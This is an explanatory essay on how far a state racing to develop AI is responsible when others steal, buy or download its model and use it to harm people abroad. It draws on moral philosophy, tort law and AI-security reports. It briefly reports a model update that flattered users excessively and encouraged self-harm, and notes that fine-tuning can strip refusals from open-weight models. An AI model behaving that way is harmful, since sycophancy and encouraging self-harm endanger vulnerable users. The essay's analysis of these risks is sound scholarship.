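# How far a state racing to develop AI is responsible when others use its AI to harm foreigners

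## The question, the three routes and the kinds of responsibility

State responsibility for AI misuse abroad is the question of how far a government is responsible when its country develops a powerful artificial intelligence system and other people use it to harm foreigners. Moral philosophers have long debated how far a person is responsible for harm that someone else freely chooses to do, and international lawyers have developed rules on when a state is responsible for wrongs it did not itself commit. Advanced AI raises both problems for a technology that is very expensive to create but cheap to copy.

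In a hypothetical case, state A is trying to build the most capable AI before a rival does. It develops a model that can find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. A can use the model to repair its own networks. But a second party, B, which may be a government, a criminal gang or one person, obtains the model and uses it to attack hospitals in a third country, C. The attack locks records, stops scanners and forces ambulances to go on to the next city, and some patients die who would have lived. Nobody in A ordered or wanted this. A is the developing state, B is the downstream user, and the patients are third-country victims, meaning people who belong to neither A nor B.

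B can get the model in three ways. In the theft variant, B breaks into a data centre in A and copies the model. In the export variant, B buys access and A's government approves the sale. In the open-release variant, the developer posts the model on the internet, where anyone may download it, and B does. The damage in C is the same in all three, but they differ in how much A knew about B beforehand and whether A could still do anything once the first hospital lost power.

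### What B has to get hold of

A modern AI model is physically a file of numbers, called weights, which the model uses to turn an input into an output. The developer sets the weights by training, which means running enormous quantities of data through the model and adjusting the numbers until its answers improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Estimates collected by the American research organisation RAND (2024) put the finished weights of such a model at a few terabytes, which would fit on a handful of ordinary hard drives.

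According to RAND, a thief who has the weights also needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from them. Running a model costs far less than training one. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and a running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). At those rates, the training bill would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These prices are from 2024 and have since changed, but a gap that large explains why a copy is worth stealing.

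A developer that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on machines it controls and sells access over the internet. It can therefore monitor use, close accounts and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. A developer that releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, gives up these controls. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A hosting website can deter casual users by deleting its own copy, but NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that people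 who already have the weights can pass them on by other means.

Built-in safeguards do not hold for long either. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with a little more training, called fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. Enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can only make removing them more laborious.

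Export can mean giving B access through servers in A or selling B the weights to run on its own machines. In the first case, A can cut off access the day after the attack. In the second, A has a contract and knows who the customer is, but has little other means of stopping further use.

With distillation, B can come close to A's model without copying the file. A developer puts many questions to one model and trains a second model on the answers, which gives the second much of the first one's ability. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes ordinary uses of the technique. Companies use it to shrink their own large models, and some, including OpenAI, offer customers tools for it. CNAS reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for extraction at scale, through unauthorised access, to build models for a foreign adversary or for firms under its jurisdiction.

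Distillation takes more work than stealing the weights and copies the model less exactly. The distiller needs a model to start from and the computing power to train it, and the result is a new model, improved most in the skills the distiller chose to ask about. The distiller also has to send its questions through a provider's interface, where the provider may notice them, whereas a thief who has the weights can work unobserved. It is hard to measure how much ability transfers. CNAS notes that a clean measurement would mean training the same model twice, with and without the borrowed answers, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that the companies keep to themselves. In the running example, distillation belongs with theft when B reaches A's model under false names or in breach of its terms. But B then attacks the hospitals with a model that A did not build, which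 will matter in assessing what A contributed.

All three routes have current examples. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The US government is seeking foreign buyers for complete packages of American AI, as Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) discusses the argument over the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

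### What racing changes

A racing state develops AI faster, or with less security, than it would if it had no rival, in order to beat that rival or keep up with it. Whether a state is racing therefore doesn't depend on whether it leads the world in AI or trails badly.

Armstrong and colleagues modelled in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on their work. In a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. They race without end if the risk is low and do not race if it is high. Restraint becomes harder to sustain when each firm can hide what its systems can do.

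Experimental subjects respond to the same pressures. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a race in which the unsafe option was faster. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose it, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. Both competition and appetite for risk shaped their choices, which suggests that a competitor can cut safety without having underestimated the danger. But a cabinet, unlike these players, has advisers and laws to contend with, so the experiment is better evidence that the pressure exists than of how far a government would give in to it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) conjectures that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. Regulation can sometimes restrain such a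 race within one country, but this is much harder between countries.

The race's effect on security may matter most for the patients in C. Some of the protections that would keep out the best-resourced thieves, such as secure hardware supply chains and facilities, would probably take years to put in place, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a racing state has a reason not to wait. Rivalry also gives A a reason to guard its model, since a theft by the rival would wipe out A's lead. But that reason does less to protect C's hospitals if the most likely attacker is a criminal gang, because a gang having the model would not set A back in the race.

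Racing also gives a state reasons to share the technology willingly. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) says that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" and that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, though it leaves the decision to release a model to its developer. On the plan's official page, *America's AI Action Plan*, the government commits itself to driving the adoption of American AI throughout the world. In a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*, it warned that failing to meet foreign demand would be an "unforced error" that sent other countries to America's rivals. The government does care who gets the technology, and the plan includes checks meant to keep exports away from adversaries, such as location verification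 on advanced chips. Still, a state with this outlook gains something each time its models spread, so it cannot easily describe their spread as a misfortune.

### Four questions in one word

Two people who disagree about whether A is "responsible" for the deaths in C may be answering different questions. One may mean that A contributed to the harm, in that its conduct was one of the causes of the deaths. The other may mean that A was at fault, because it did something it should not have done or failed to do something it should have done. Two further questions are whether A owes the victims anything, such as money, an apology, or engineers to get the hospital systems running again, and whether others may impose costs on A, for instance through sanctions or a court.

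Lending a car shows how a person can bear some of these kinds of responsibility without others. Suppose Maria lends her car to her brother, who is sober, licensed and has never had an accident. He glances at his phone and knocks down a cyclist. Maria contributed to the injury, since without her car he would have taken the bus. She was not at fault, because she knew of no reason to refuse him. She may still owe the cyclist compensation if the law where she lives makes owners pay for injuries their cars cause. A court could then order her to pay, but it would have no grounds to punish her. Now suppose her brother is drunk when she gives him the keys, but by luck he gets home without hitting anyone. Maria is plainly at fault, and the police may have grounds to penalise her, but she has not contributed to any injury and owes no one compensation.

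The answers about A's responsibility to C can differ in the same way. If A guarded its model as well as any state could and B stole it anyway, A's work contributed to the attack, but A may have done nothing wrong. If A let a developer publish the model without testing it, A may be at fault even if B never uses it. Who may enforce A's responsibility is a separate question. C might be entitled to compensation from A even though a fourth country, which lost nothing, has no right to impose sanctions.

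Each question also has a moral and a legal form. A could have acted badly when no rule of international law forbade it, and a treaty could require A to pay for damage that no reasonable person would blame it for.

### Why it matters that the victims are foreign

If B had attacked hospitals in A, the injured and their families could have voted against the government whose policy exposed them, and might have sued it. As citizens, they would at least have shared in whatever A gained from being ahead. People in C did not choose A's government or its decision to race, and A's leaders lose no votes by neglecting them.

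A's courts are unlikely to make up for this, if the United States is any guide. American law allows suits against the federal government for its employees' negligence, but the U.S. Code's *§ 2680. Exceptions* excludes "any claim arising in a foreign country" and claims over an official's use of discretion, even where the official abused it. The first exclusion would bar claims for the hospitals' losses, and the second probably would too if the claims were over a decision to approve an export or to leave a security standard loose.

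The victims might sue the company that made the model. A group of Falun Gong practitioners brought a similar suit against Cisco, alleging that it had developed surveillance technology that the Chinese government used to identify and seize them. They relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law. In *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that judges may not create new rights to sue under that statute, which leaves no liability under it for aiding such violations. It also ruled that a separate act on torture does not cover those who only help a torturer. The Court reasoned that creating a right to sue is a job for Congress and that such suits can disturb foreign relations. It did not find that Cisco had behaved properly. Congress remains free to act, but until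 it does, a foreigner with a good moral claim against an American supplier may have nowhere in America to bring it.

A's citizens bear some risk from A's models and get medicines, tools and income in return, while people in C may get only the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that communities in poorer regions could miss out on AI's benefits without open weights to download and adapt, because they cannot pay to train leading models themselves. Open release puts the model within reach of more potential attackers than the other routes do, but it could also help C's own engineers find the flaws in their hospitals' software before B does. An export programme can give C a share of the benefits too, for a price, although Chatham House criticises the American plan for treating the rest of the world as a market for either the United States or China to supply. When B steals the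 model, C's engineers have no copy to work with.

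## Does another agent's free choice end the first agent's responsibility?

If C's government blames A for the deaths, A can reply that B attacked the hospitals and nobody made it do so. People reason the same way when they say that a shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife has no part in a stabbing. B is an intervening agent, someone whose free choice comes between an earlier act and the resulting harm. Some philosophers and lawyers hold that such a choice ends A's responsibility for the harm, and some that it only reduces it. Others think the choice makes no difference in itself, so any excuse A has must rest on something else, such as how little A could have known.

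### The voluntary intervention principle

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's 1959 book on causation in the law contains the classic statement of the view that a second agent's free choice ends the first agent's responsibility. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, quotes it and calls the view the voluntary intervention principle. Under this principle, a second person's "free, deliberate and informed intervention" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, provided that the two were not acting in concert and that the second either intended the harm or recklessly risked it. Anglo-American tort law, which deals with compensation, also accepts versions of the principle.

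Michael Moore, a legal philosopher and critic of the principle, sets out the reasoning behind it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. The first premise is that a cause must at least be necessary for its effect, as A's model was if B could not have attacked without it. But countless things are necessary for any event, including the electricity in B's building. Hart and Honoré therefore counted only free and informed human actions and freak coincidences as causes, and treated the rest as background conditions. Their last premise is that such an action or coincidence causes an outcome only if no other comes between it and the outcome. B's attack is a free and informed action that comes between A's work and the deaths, so on this reasoning A's work is only a background condition, like the electricity.

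The standard doctrine can give startling results. In one of Moore's cases, a man builds a bomb and puts it against a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that the blast will kill the guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A passing stranger relights it just to see an explosion. Under the doctrine, the first man did not legally cause the guard's death, although he had foreseen it.

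On Moore's summary of the case law, a later choice ends the defendant's responsibility only if it meets several conditions. The later act must contribute significantly to the harm, and its motive must not come from the defendant. The later actor must have intended the harm or, in some cases, been reckless about it; negligence is not enough. He must also be in control of his body and free from threats, necessity and legal compulsion, and he must not be very young, insane or very drunk.

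A gang that locks hospital records for ransom meets all these conditions. But if the gang attacks a bank and its code spreads to the hospitals through a mistake that falls short of recklessness, it was only negligent towards the patients, and A loses the defence. The condition about motive could matter if B is A's rival. Racing may give B a reason to steal the model, because B fears being left behind, but it gives B no reason to attack hospitals in C. A could therefore probably still say that the motive for the harm was B's own.

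Even where the principle applies, it clears A only of responsibility for the deaths. If A guarded its data centre badly, it was careless before any theft, and B's later choice cannot change that.

### Does the principle have a foundation?

Honoré himself defended the principle in 2001, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry titled *Causation in the law*. He argued that people need to be able to call some successes and failures their own. If everyone who made an outcome possible had an equal share in it, a student's exam result would belong as much to her parents, teachers and doctor as to her. This is a good reason to think that the student has a special claim to the result. But A needs the equivalent of a stronger conclusion, that her teachers have no claim at all, and the argument does not show that.

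Another argument is based on how people explain events. The most persuasive explanation usually picks out something abnormal or deliberate, so an investigator explaining the hospital failures would name the gang and leave out the electricity. Honoré reports the critics' reply that a good way of choosing explanations need not be a good way of deciding who is responsible. An official investigating how a small gang got such a weapon would instead name A's laboratory. John Gardner, in an undated essay also called *Causation in the Law*, sees a related gap. A later cause may be needed to complete the explanation, but it is hard to see why adding it should remove an earlier one.

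Hart and Honoré also relied on the theory that a free agent starts a new chain of causes by acting. The criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish similarly wrote that, in criminal law, voluntary actions cannot be "said to be caused". If that were right, A's work could not have caused B's attack. Bazargan-Forward thinks others have criticised this theory sufficiently, and he points mainly to a 2000 article by Moore.

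The theory fits badly with ordinary life. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, observes that asking a stranger for directions would be hard to make sense of if the question could not help cause the answer. A choice can be free and still have causes. Blomberg also imagines a poisoner and a third man who has the antidote and is free to save the victim or not. If the third man does nothing, the poison is still a cause of the death.

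Moore demands that the law's causal distinctions match real differences in the world. Beebee (2013), in *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation*, explains that he applies this demand to the distinction between intervening causes and other causes. But critics doubt that metaphysics can settle the matter. Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, objects that Moore relies too heavily on his own intuitions, and Alexander (2011), in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law*, finds some of his results counterintuitive. Gardner warns against assuming that a distinction physicists cannot see is not causal, since historians and lawyers may track causal differences of their own. Moore's attack removes one support for the principle without offering an agreed theory to replace it.

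In a passage from *Reckless Complicity* (1997) that Bazargan-Forward quotes, Kadish called the special treatment of human intervention part of "an ingrained view of the world" and admitted that its origin "is a bit mysterious". Bazargan-Forward, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, calls the idea that intervention matters this way "an intuition in search of a foundation". An intuition can be sound even if nobody has explained it, and this one is old and widely shared. But it is much weaker evidence if something else that usually accompanies human intervention would explain the intuition just as well.

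### The vandal and the wind

Bazargan-Forward defines agentially mediated harm without relying on any theory of causation. A harm is agentially mediated if an earlier act significantly raised the probability that someone else would voluntarily do what caused it, if neither that person's act nor the harm would have happened without the earlier act, and if the earlier actor knew this or was in a position to know it. The definition covers a woman who lends her car knowing that the borrower plans to race it illegally, and people who never thought about the danger but should have. It does not cover A's case if B would otherwise have found an equally good model.

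He uses two examples to isolate the difference that another person's choice makes. In Bulldozer 1, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. In Bulldozer 2, the worker forgets to lock the parking brake despite a gale forecast, and the wind pushes the bulldozer backwards, damaging property. In both cases the worker was careless, the damage came from the risk that made his conduct careless, and he would have hated the result.

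It is difficult to see why the worker should be less responsible when a vandal intervenes than when the wind does. In Bulldozer 1, the victims can also blame and sue the vandal, who in Bazargan-Forward's view wrongs the worker as well as them. But that does not make the worker's own conduct any better. If the vandal escapes, Bazargan-Forward thinks the victims may demand compensation from the worker. He does not claim to have settled whether an intervening agent ever makes the first person's conduct less bad than if the same risk came from nature, but given his examples, anyone who thinks it does should explain the difference.

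The equivalent of Bulldozer 2 for state A would be a careless update to its model that unintentionally crashes hospital systems in C. Few people would let A deny responsibility for that. If they let A deny it when a gang does the damage, they need a reason, and some of the practical differences between people and weather count against excusing A. Unlike wind, thieves search for weaknesses such as an unlocked brake, so a known weakness is more dangerous when the threat is human. But the police deter vandals, so a worker may reasonably rely on them for part of the protection. A can rely on deterrence much less if the gang operates from a country that will not arrest it.

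### Does responsibility shrink with distance?

The philosopher Adam Hosein has proposed a milder view, Weak Intervening Agency, to explain how a soldier could be a legitimate target in war when the civilians who made his weapons are not. On this view, people bear less responsibility for a harm the further they are from it, and this affects what others may do to them in self-defence. Their responsibility falls further as more people intervene, and it falls more when those people act freely than when they are coerced.

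Two cases from the same debate count against Hosein's view. Ten people find a small fire in a house and decide to make it a big one, knowing that the owner is trapped inside. In one version they stand in a line and pass logs to the person at the end, who throws them on the fire. In the other they stand in a circle around the fire and each throws logs on. Hosein's view implies that people farther from the fire in the line are less responsible, while everyone in the circle is equally responsible. Yet it is hard to believe that the person farthest from the fire could reduce his responsibility for burning the owner alive by choosing where to stand.

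Hosein's defenders could answer that the ten share a plan, and that distance matters only when people act separately. A and B share no plan, so on this answer Hosein's view could still apply to AI. But suppose a man tells the Nazi authorities that his neighbours are hiding a Jewish woman, and takes no part in the raid. A desk officer, his superiors, the men who arrest her and the guards on the train all make their own choices before she reaches the camp. None of those choices seems to make the informer less responsible.

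The informer is so clearly responsible because he knew what would happen. The longer the chain, the harder it usually is to foresee the outcome. A shop assistant who sells a gun that is later used in a robbery could not have predicted the robbery, but a friend who lends the robber a gun for the job could. This difference in foresight explains most of the appeal of Hosein's view. It also explains why the view fails in the informer's case, where the chain is long but the outcome was clear from the start.

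### Full blame for someone else's act

Blomberg goes further and argues that one person can be fully, though not solely, blameworthy for what another person freely and intentionally does. He compares two cases. In the first, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots him, knowing that the shot has an 80% chance of killing him. In the second, Stringer truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Stringer knows Omar well enough to put the chance that Mouzone will die as a result at 80%. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he decides to kill Mouzone and does.

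Blomberg's argument starts from the premise that people directly control very little of what they cause. When Stringer fires the gun, he directly controls only the movement of his finger. He is responsible for the death because he intended and foresaw that this movement would cause it, and it did so roughly as he expected. When he talks to Omar, he directly controls only the movements of his mouth, and he again intends and foresees the death that follows. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is equally to blame in both cases. The argument works only for people who accept that someone can be responsible for results that depend partly on luck, and Blomberg assumes this without defending it.

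One objection is that Omar is less reliable than a gun, since he might see a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Blomberg replies that reliability matters because it usually helps people foresee results. Stringer can foresee this result, so he is not excused just because things might easily have gone differently.

The argument does not cover most racing states, because they lack Stringer's intention. He wants Mouzone dead, whereas A would much prefer that B had never used its model. Blomberg thinks that people can also be responsible for wrongs they bring about through recklessness or negligence, but he describes them as "less than fully" blameworthy and does not say how much less. In one of his examples, which is closer to A's position, a doctor carelessly fails to tell a colleague that a standard treatment for premature babies has turned out to be harmful, and the colleague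 goes on using it. Blomberg holds the doctor blameworthy for the colleague's use of the treatment as well as for the injury. This case still differs from A's, because the colleague meant well and B does not. The full argument would apply to A if it passed its model to a militia so that the militia would attack C.

Part of Blomberg's case does apply to states that intend no harm. He rejects the "pie model", on which there is a fixed amount of blame for each wrong, so blaming one person more means blaming others less. Michael Zimmerman, whom he cites, criticised the same assumption in a 1985 paper on intervening agents. Without that assumption, C can hold the gang fully to blame for the attack and still ask how careless A was, and A's fault is no smaller because the gang's was worse.

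Blomberg accepts that the law may be right to keep a rule he thinks is morally mistaken. A court judges events from outside and afterwards, and often cannot tell what the first person foresaw. A tribunal judging A might find this even harder, since the evidence of what A's officials expected could be classified.

### Is it only a matter of probability?

A simple explanation of the intuition, from Kadish, is that harm is less likely when it requires someone else to act. If leaving a model poorly guarded creates a 50% chance that a gang will use it in an attack, and the attack has a 50% chance of killing someone, then the carelessness creates a 25% chance of a death, half the risk the gang imposes by attacking. On this account, the first agent is less at fault than the second because it took a smaller risk with other people's lives.

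Bazargan-Forward shows that the calculation can give the opposite result. His figures can be applied to a model stolen because of A's carelessness, where neither A nor the thieves intend anyone to die. There is a 95% chance that a skilled gang will get the model, and its attack would have a 95% chance of killing someone. There is a 5% chance that the model will go instead to a clumsy gang, whose attack would have only a 5% chance of killing someone. A's carelessness creates a 90.25% risk of death through the skilled gang (95% of 95%) and a 0.25% risk through the clumsy one (5% of 5%, misprinted in the paper as 0.0025%), for a total of 90.5%.

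Suppose the clumsy gang gets the model and, against the odds, a patient dies. The gang imposed a 5% risk, and A had imposed one about 18 times as large. Many people would still think the gang did something worse, so they cannot be comparing the two by probability alone. But the example hurts A's case more than it helps, because it shows that A cannot assume it took a small risk just because somebody else had to act before anyone was hurt.

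Involving more people doesn't always make an outcome less likely. A gang that buys its tools may manage an attack it couldn't have carried out alone. Numbers matter even more with open release. If 1,000 people download a model and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of attacking a hospital with it, the chance that at least one of them will is about 63%.

If a second agent's involvement makes harm less likely, the first agent has taken a smaller risk and is to that extent less at fault. But the same would be true if the harm depended on an unlikely storm, so it is the lower risk that reduces the fault, not the second agent's free choice.

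### When the duty was to guard against the intruder

The law makes an exception where the defendant had a duty to prevent the kind of intervention that occurred. In the English case of *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a client's house left the front door unlocked when he went out to get wallpaper, and a thief came in and stole jewellery. The thief's act was free and informed enough to meet Hart and Honoré's test, yet the decorator was liable. The duty to lock the door existed to keep thieves out, and it would give the householder little protection if a theft automatically cleared whoever had left the door unlocked.

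Honoré's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the exception through a broader idea, that responsibility covers the kind of harm the broken rule was meant to prevent. Suppose a rule requires a factory to fence its machines so that workers don't touch them. A worker whose health suffers from the noise cannot base a claim on a missing fence, even if a fence would have muffled the machine, because the rule was not meant to prevent noise.

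In *Dorset Yacht Company v Home Office* (1970), young offenders in the British government's custody damaged yachts while on an outing to the coast. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yachts' owners a duty of care. Gardner explains that such vandalism is rather predictable, so a court may well not treat it as breaking the chain of causation. The offenders' youth and the government's control over them may both have helped the owners' case, so *Stansbie* is the better precedent for a theft by adult strangers. Gardner adds that a criminal court would normally treat the Home Office as an accomplice at most. C's victims mainly want compensation, so the civil cases are the better comparison for them.

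Applying these cases to A raises two difficulties. The decorator owed his duty to the householder whose jewellery disappeared, but A has promised the patients in C nothing. If the thief had taken the decorator's ladder and robbed a house across town, the owner of that house would have found it harder to hold the decorator responsible. The patients' claim requires a duty that A owes to them, and the exception does not create one.

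The other difficulty is how to describe the risk. Honoré imagines someone who wrongfully blocks a path and forces a walker to go beside a canal. If the walker falls in, the person who blocked the path is responsible. If a passer-by throws the walker in, most people would blame the passer-by, but Honoré wonders whether being thrown in is a different risk from falling in. A's security rules raise the same problem. If their only purpose is to keep the model from a rival government, A could argue that an attack on foreign hospitals by criminals was not a danger they were meant to prevent. But the rules were meant to prevent such an attack if their purpose is to keep a dangerous tool away from anyone who might misuse it.

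### Theft, export and open release

Applied strictly, the voluntary intervention principle treats the three variants alike. The gang that steals the model, the customer that buys it and the stranger who downloads it all choose freely to attack, and none of them acts in concert with A. Only the duty-to-guard exception distinguishes the variants, and it fits theft best. Oddly, a state that did its best to keep the gang out might then have to argue over whether the exception applies, while one that sold the model to a customer it had good reason to suspect could simply cite the customer's free choice. Lawyers avoid this result with separate rules on complicity, which means that the principle was never meant to decide such cases alone.

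Hosein's view does distinguish between the variants, but by the wrong feature, the number of agents between A and the harm. On this view, A would bear less responsibility if it sold the model through a reseller than if it sold it directly, even if it knew who the final customer was. If A released the model openly, one person might remove its safeguards, another might build it into a hacking tool and a third might use the tool to attack the hospital. Each would reduce A's responsibility a little more, even though A could have predicted these acts when it released the model.

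If B's choice makes no difference in itself, A's responsibility in each variant depends on what A could foresee, how much risk it took and what it could have done about that risk. For theft, this includes how likely a break-in was and whether A, to stay ahead in the race, delayed protections it knew it needed. For export, it depends on what A knew about its customer, and A's position is worst if the customer had attacked hospitals before. In an open release, A has no particular customer to judge, but it can test the model beforehand and estimate how many people will download it. A may therefore have good reason to expect an attack even if it can't identify a likely attacker.

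This last approach has the best support. It gives the same answer for the vandal and the wind, and it explains why the informer is no less responsible for the long chain of officials after him. It also preserves much of the appeal of the voluntary intervention principle, because other people's free choices are often hard to predict. Someone who could not have predicted them has an excuse that is not available to a state that was warned about the gang, the customer or the downloaders.

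## Enabling harm, and what duties to compatriots can excuse

Even if B's free choice doesn't excuse A, A can still deny having harmed anyone. A can argue that B harmed the patients and A only made it possible, which would make A what Bazargan-Forward calls an enabling agent. Most people think harming someone is much harder to justify than failing to help, and A's conduct seems to fall between the two.

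Barry, Lindauer and Øverland illustrate the difference with a broken arm in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*. We generally think that a person may not break a stranger's arm to save her own, or even to save the arms of two other people. It seems more acceptable to let the stranger's arm break for either reason. Someone who broke the arm also owes the stranger substantial compensation, while someone who let it break owes much less, or nothing. So how we classify A's conduct affects both what could justify it and what A owes C once patients have died.

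### The cart cases

Philosophers have traditionally sorted conduct of this kind into doing harm and allowing it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, writing about rich countries and global poverty, add a third category, enabling harm. Their first test is whether an explanation of how the person was relevant to the harm refers to something he did. Their second is whether a complete causal process runs from that action to the harm. Someone who does harm meets both tests, and someone who merely allows it meets neither. Someone who enables harm meets only the first, because his action is relevant to the harm but no complete causal process connects them.

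Four cases, adapted from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, show how the tests work. In each, a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom, who is sitting at the bottom.

- **Push.** John pushes the cart. His push is the relevant action, and its energy travels through the cart to Tom, so John does harm.
- **Stayback.** The cart is already rolling. John could stop it by putting a rock in its way, but he does nothing, so he allows harm.
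- **Remove.** The cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it. John takes the rock away.
- **Interpose.** The cart is rolling and Tom could get out of its way, but John puts down a rock that blocks his escape.

In Remove and Interpose, John's action makes a difference, but the cart was moving before he acted, and no process runs from him through the cart to Tom. On Barry and Øverland's view, he enables harm.

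Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, finds the second test too vague. She cites another of their cases, Dislodge, in which Sue removes a rock that is holding a cart in place at the top of the hill. Barry and Øverland count this as doing harm because Sue releases energy stored in the cart. Woollard asks what releasing energy has in common with transferring it, and whether other mechanisms would count. She points out that a bank transfer or a new law can also be part of an unbroken sequence, although neither works by pushing anything. Publishing a file of model weights raises the same difficulty. Dislodge also shows that removing a rock can count as doing harm if nothing was moving beforehand. Similarly, there may be no danger to hold back before A builds its model.

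### Is enabling closer to doing or to allowing?

Anyone who recognises only doing and allowing must classify Remove as one or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports that Bennett and Warren Quinn call all such cases doing, since the harm happens because the person acts. Kadri Vihvelin and Terrance Tomkow would also say that John does harm in Remove. Philippa Foot instead looks at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. On her view, a person does harm by starting the sequence or by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped, but only allows harm by removing an obstacle to it. Foot connects this distinction with rights, because rights against interference are generally stronger than rights to help.

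Samuel Rickless agrees with Foot that removing an obstacle is a way of allowing harm. Matthew Hanser puts it in a separate category, "preventing people from being saved", but considers it morally no worse than allowing harm, other things being equal. He thinks it is worse if what the victim needs to survive does not belong to the agent.

Withdrawing protection from someone can look like either doing harm or allowing it. If a doctor unplugs a patient from a respirator to save five others who have just arrived, the doctor seems to let the patient die. But if a firefighter sets up a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy snatches it away, the enemy seems to kill the jumper. Jeff McMahan therefore counts some of these cases as doing and others as allowing. On his account, a person who withdraws protection merely allows harm only if he provided it himself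 and it either needs more from him to keep working or has not yet started to work.

Rickless replies that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement, since a passer-by who moved the net to catch five other people would merely be letting the first jumper die. A harder case for Rickless is one where someone pulls a gallows lever and opens the trapdoor under an innocent man. Rickless accepts that this is doing harm, but says it differs from the other cases because nothing threatened the man until the lever moved.

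Lippert-Rasmussen (2015) argues in *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Part of his case concerns people who act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle to harm will stay in place. C's hospitals could be in that position if A had promised to keep guarding its model and they had relied on that promise when planning their own defences.

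Woollard thinks that whether removing an obstacle counts as doing harm or allowing it can depend on who owns the obstacle. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards Victor and a parked car would stop it, but Bob drives the car away and Victor dies. Woollard says that Bob did harm if the car was Victor's, but allowed it if the car was his own. Now suppose that a snake has bitten Bob, and he will die unless he drives to hospital at once. Woollard thinks he may take his own car, even though this leaves Victor exposed, but may not take Victor's.

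In his reply, *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry (2019) says that Bob enables harm in both versions, but that taking Victor's car is worse because it also violates Victor's property rights and because Bob loses less by giving up someone else's car than by giving up his own. But ownership should not decide which category the act belongs to. The categories are supposed to help people make moral judgements, and they cannot do that if people must first settle who has a right to what.

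Barry also distinguishes enabling harm from allowing it, because someone who enables harm "gives rise to cost": the victim would have been better off if that person had been absent. A bystander who fails to help makes nobody worse off by being there. This is a good reason to expect more of an enabler than of a bystander, but it does not show why we should expect less of an enabler than of someone who does harm. Woollard reports Barry and Øverland's answer, which is that people who do harm have more control than enablers do over whether they give rise to cost. That is often true, but if John can see the cart coming and knows that Tom is below, he controls what happens to Tom as completely by removing the rock as he would by pushing the cart.

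### What people say about John

Barry, Lindauer and Øverland tested these cases on American users of MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each of their three experiments had 240 participants, 30 for each version of each case. In the culpable versions, John knows that Tom will be injured and could avoid it without any real sacrifice. In the innocent versions, he does not know and could not be expected to.

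The first experiment offered only "doing harm" and "allowing harm" as answers. When John was culpable, 83% of participants chose "doing harm" for Push and 10% chose it for Stayback. Interpose and Remove fell in between, at 60% and 63%. The second experiment added "enabling harm" as an option. In the third experiment, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

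| Case | Chose "enabling", John culpable | Chose "enabling", John innocent | Should compensate, John culpable | Should compensate, John innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 13% | 53% | 6.17 | 4.87 |
| Interpose | 53% | 77% | 6.00 | 2.60 |
| Remove | 37% | 63% | 5.87 | 2.50 |
| Stayback | 20% | 17% | 4.27 | 2.63 |

When John was culpable, participants expected about as much of him for enabling the injury as for causing it directly by pushing the cart, and clearly less for failing to stop the cart. When he was innocent, they treated enabling the injury like failing to stop the cart, and expected much of him only if he had pushed it. With 30 people for each version, the study could have missed small differences, but the main pattern is strong.

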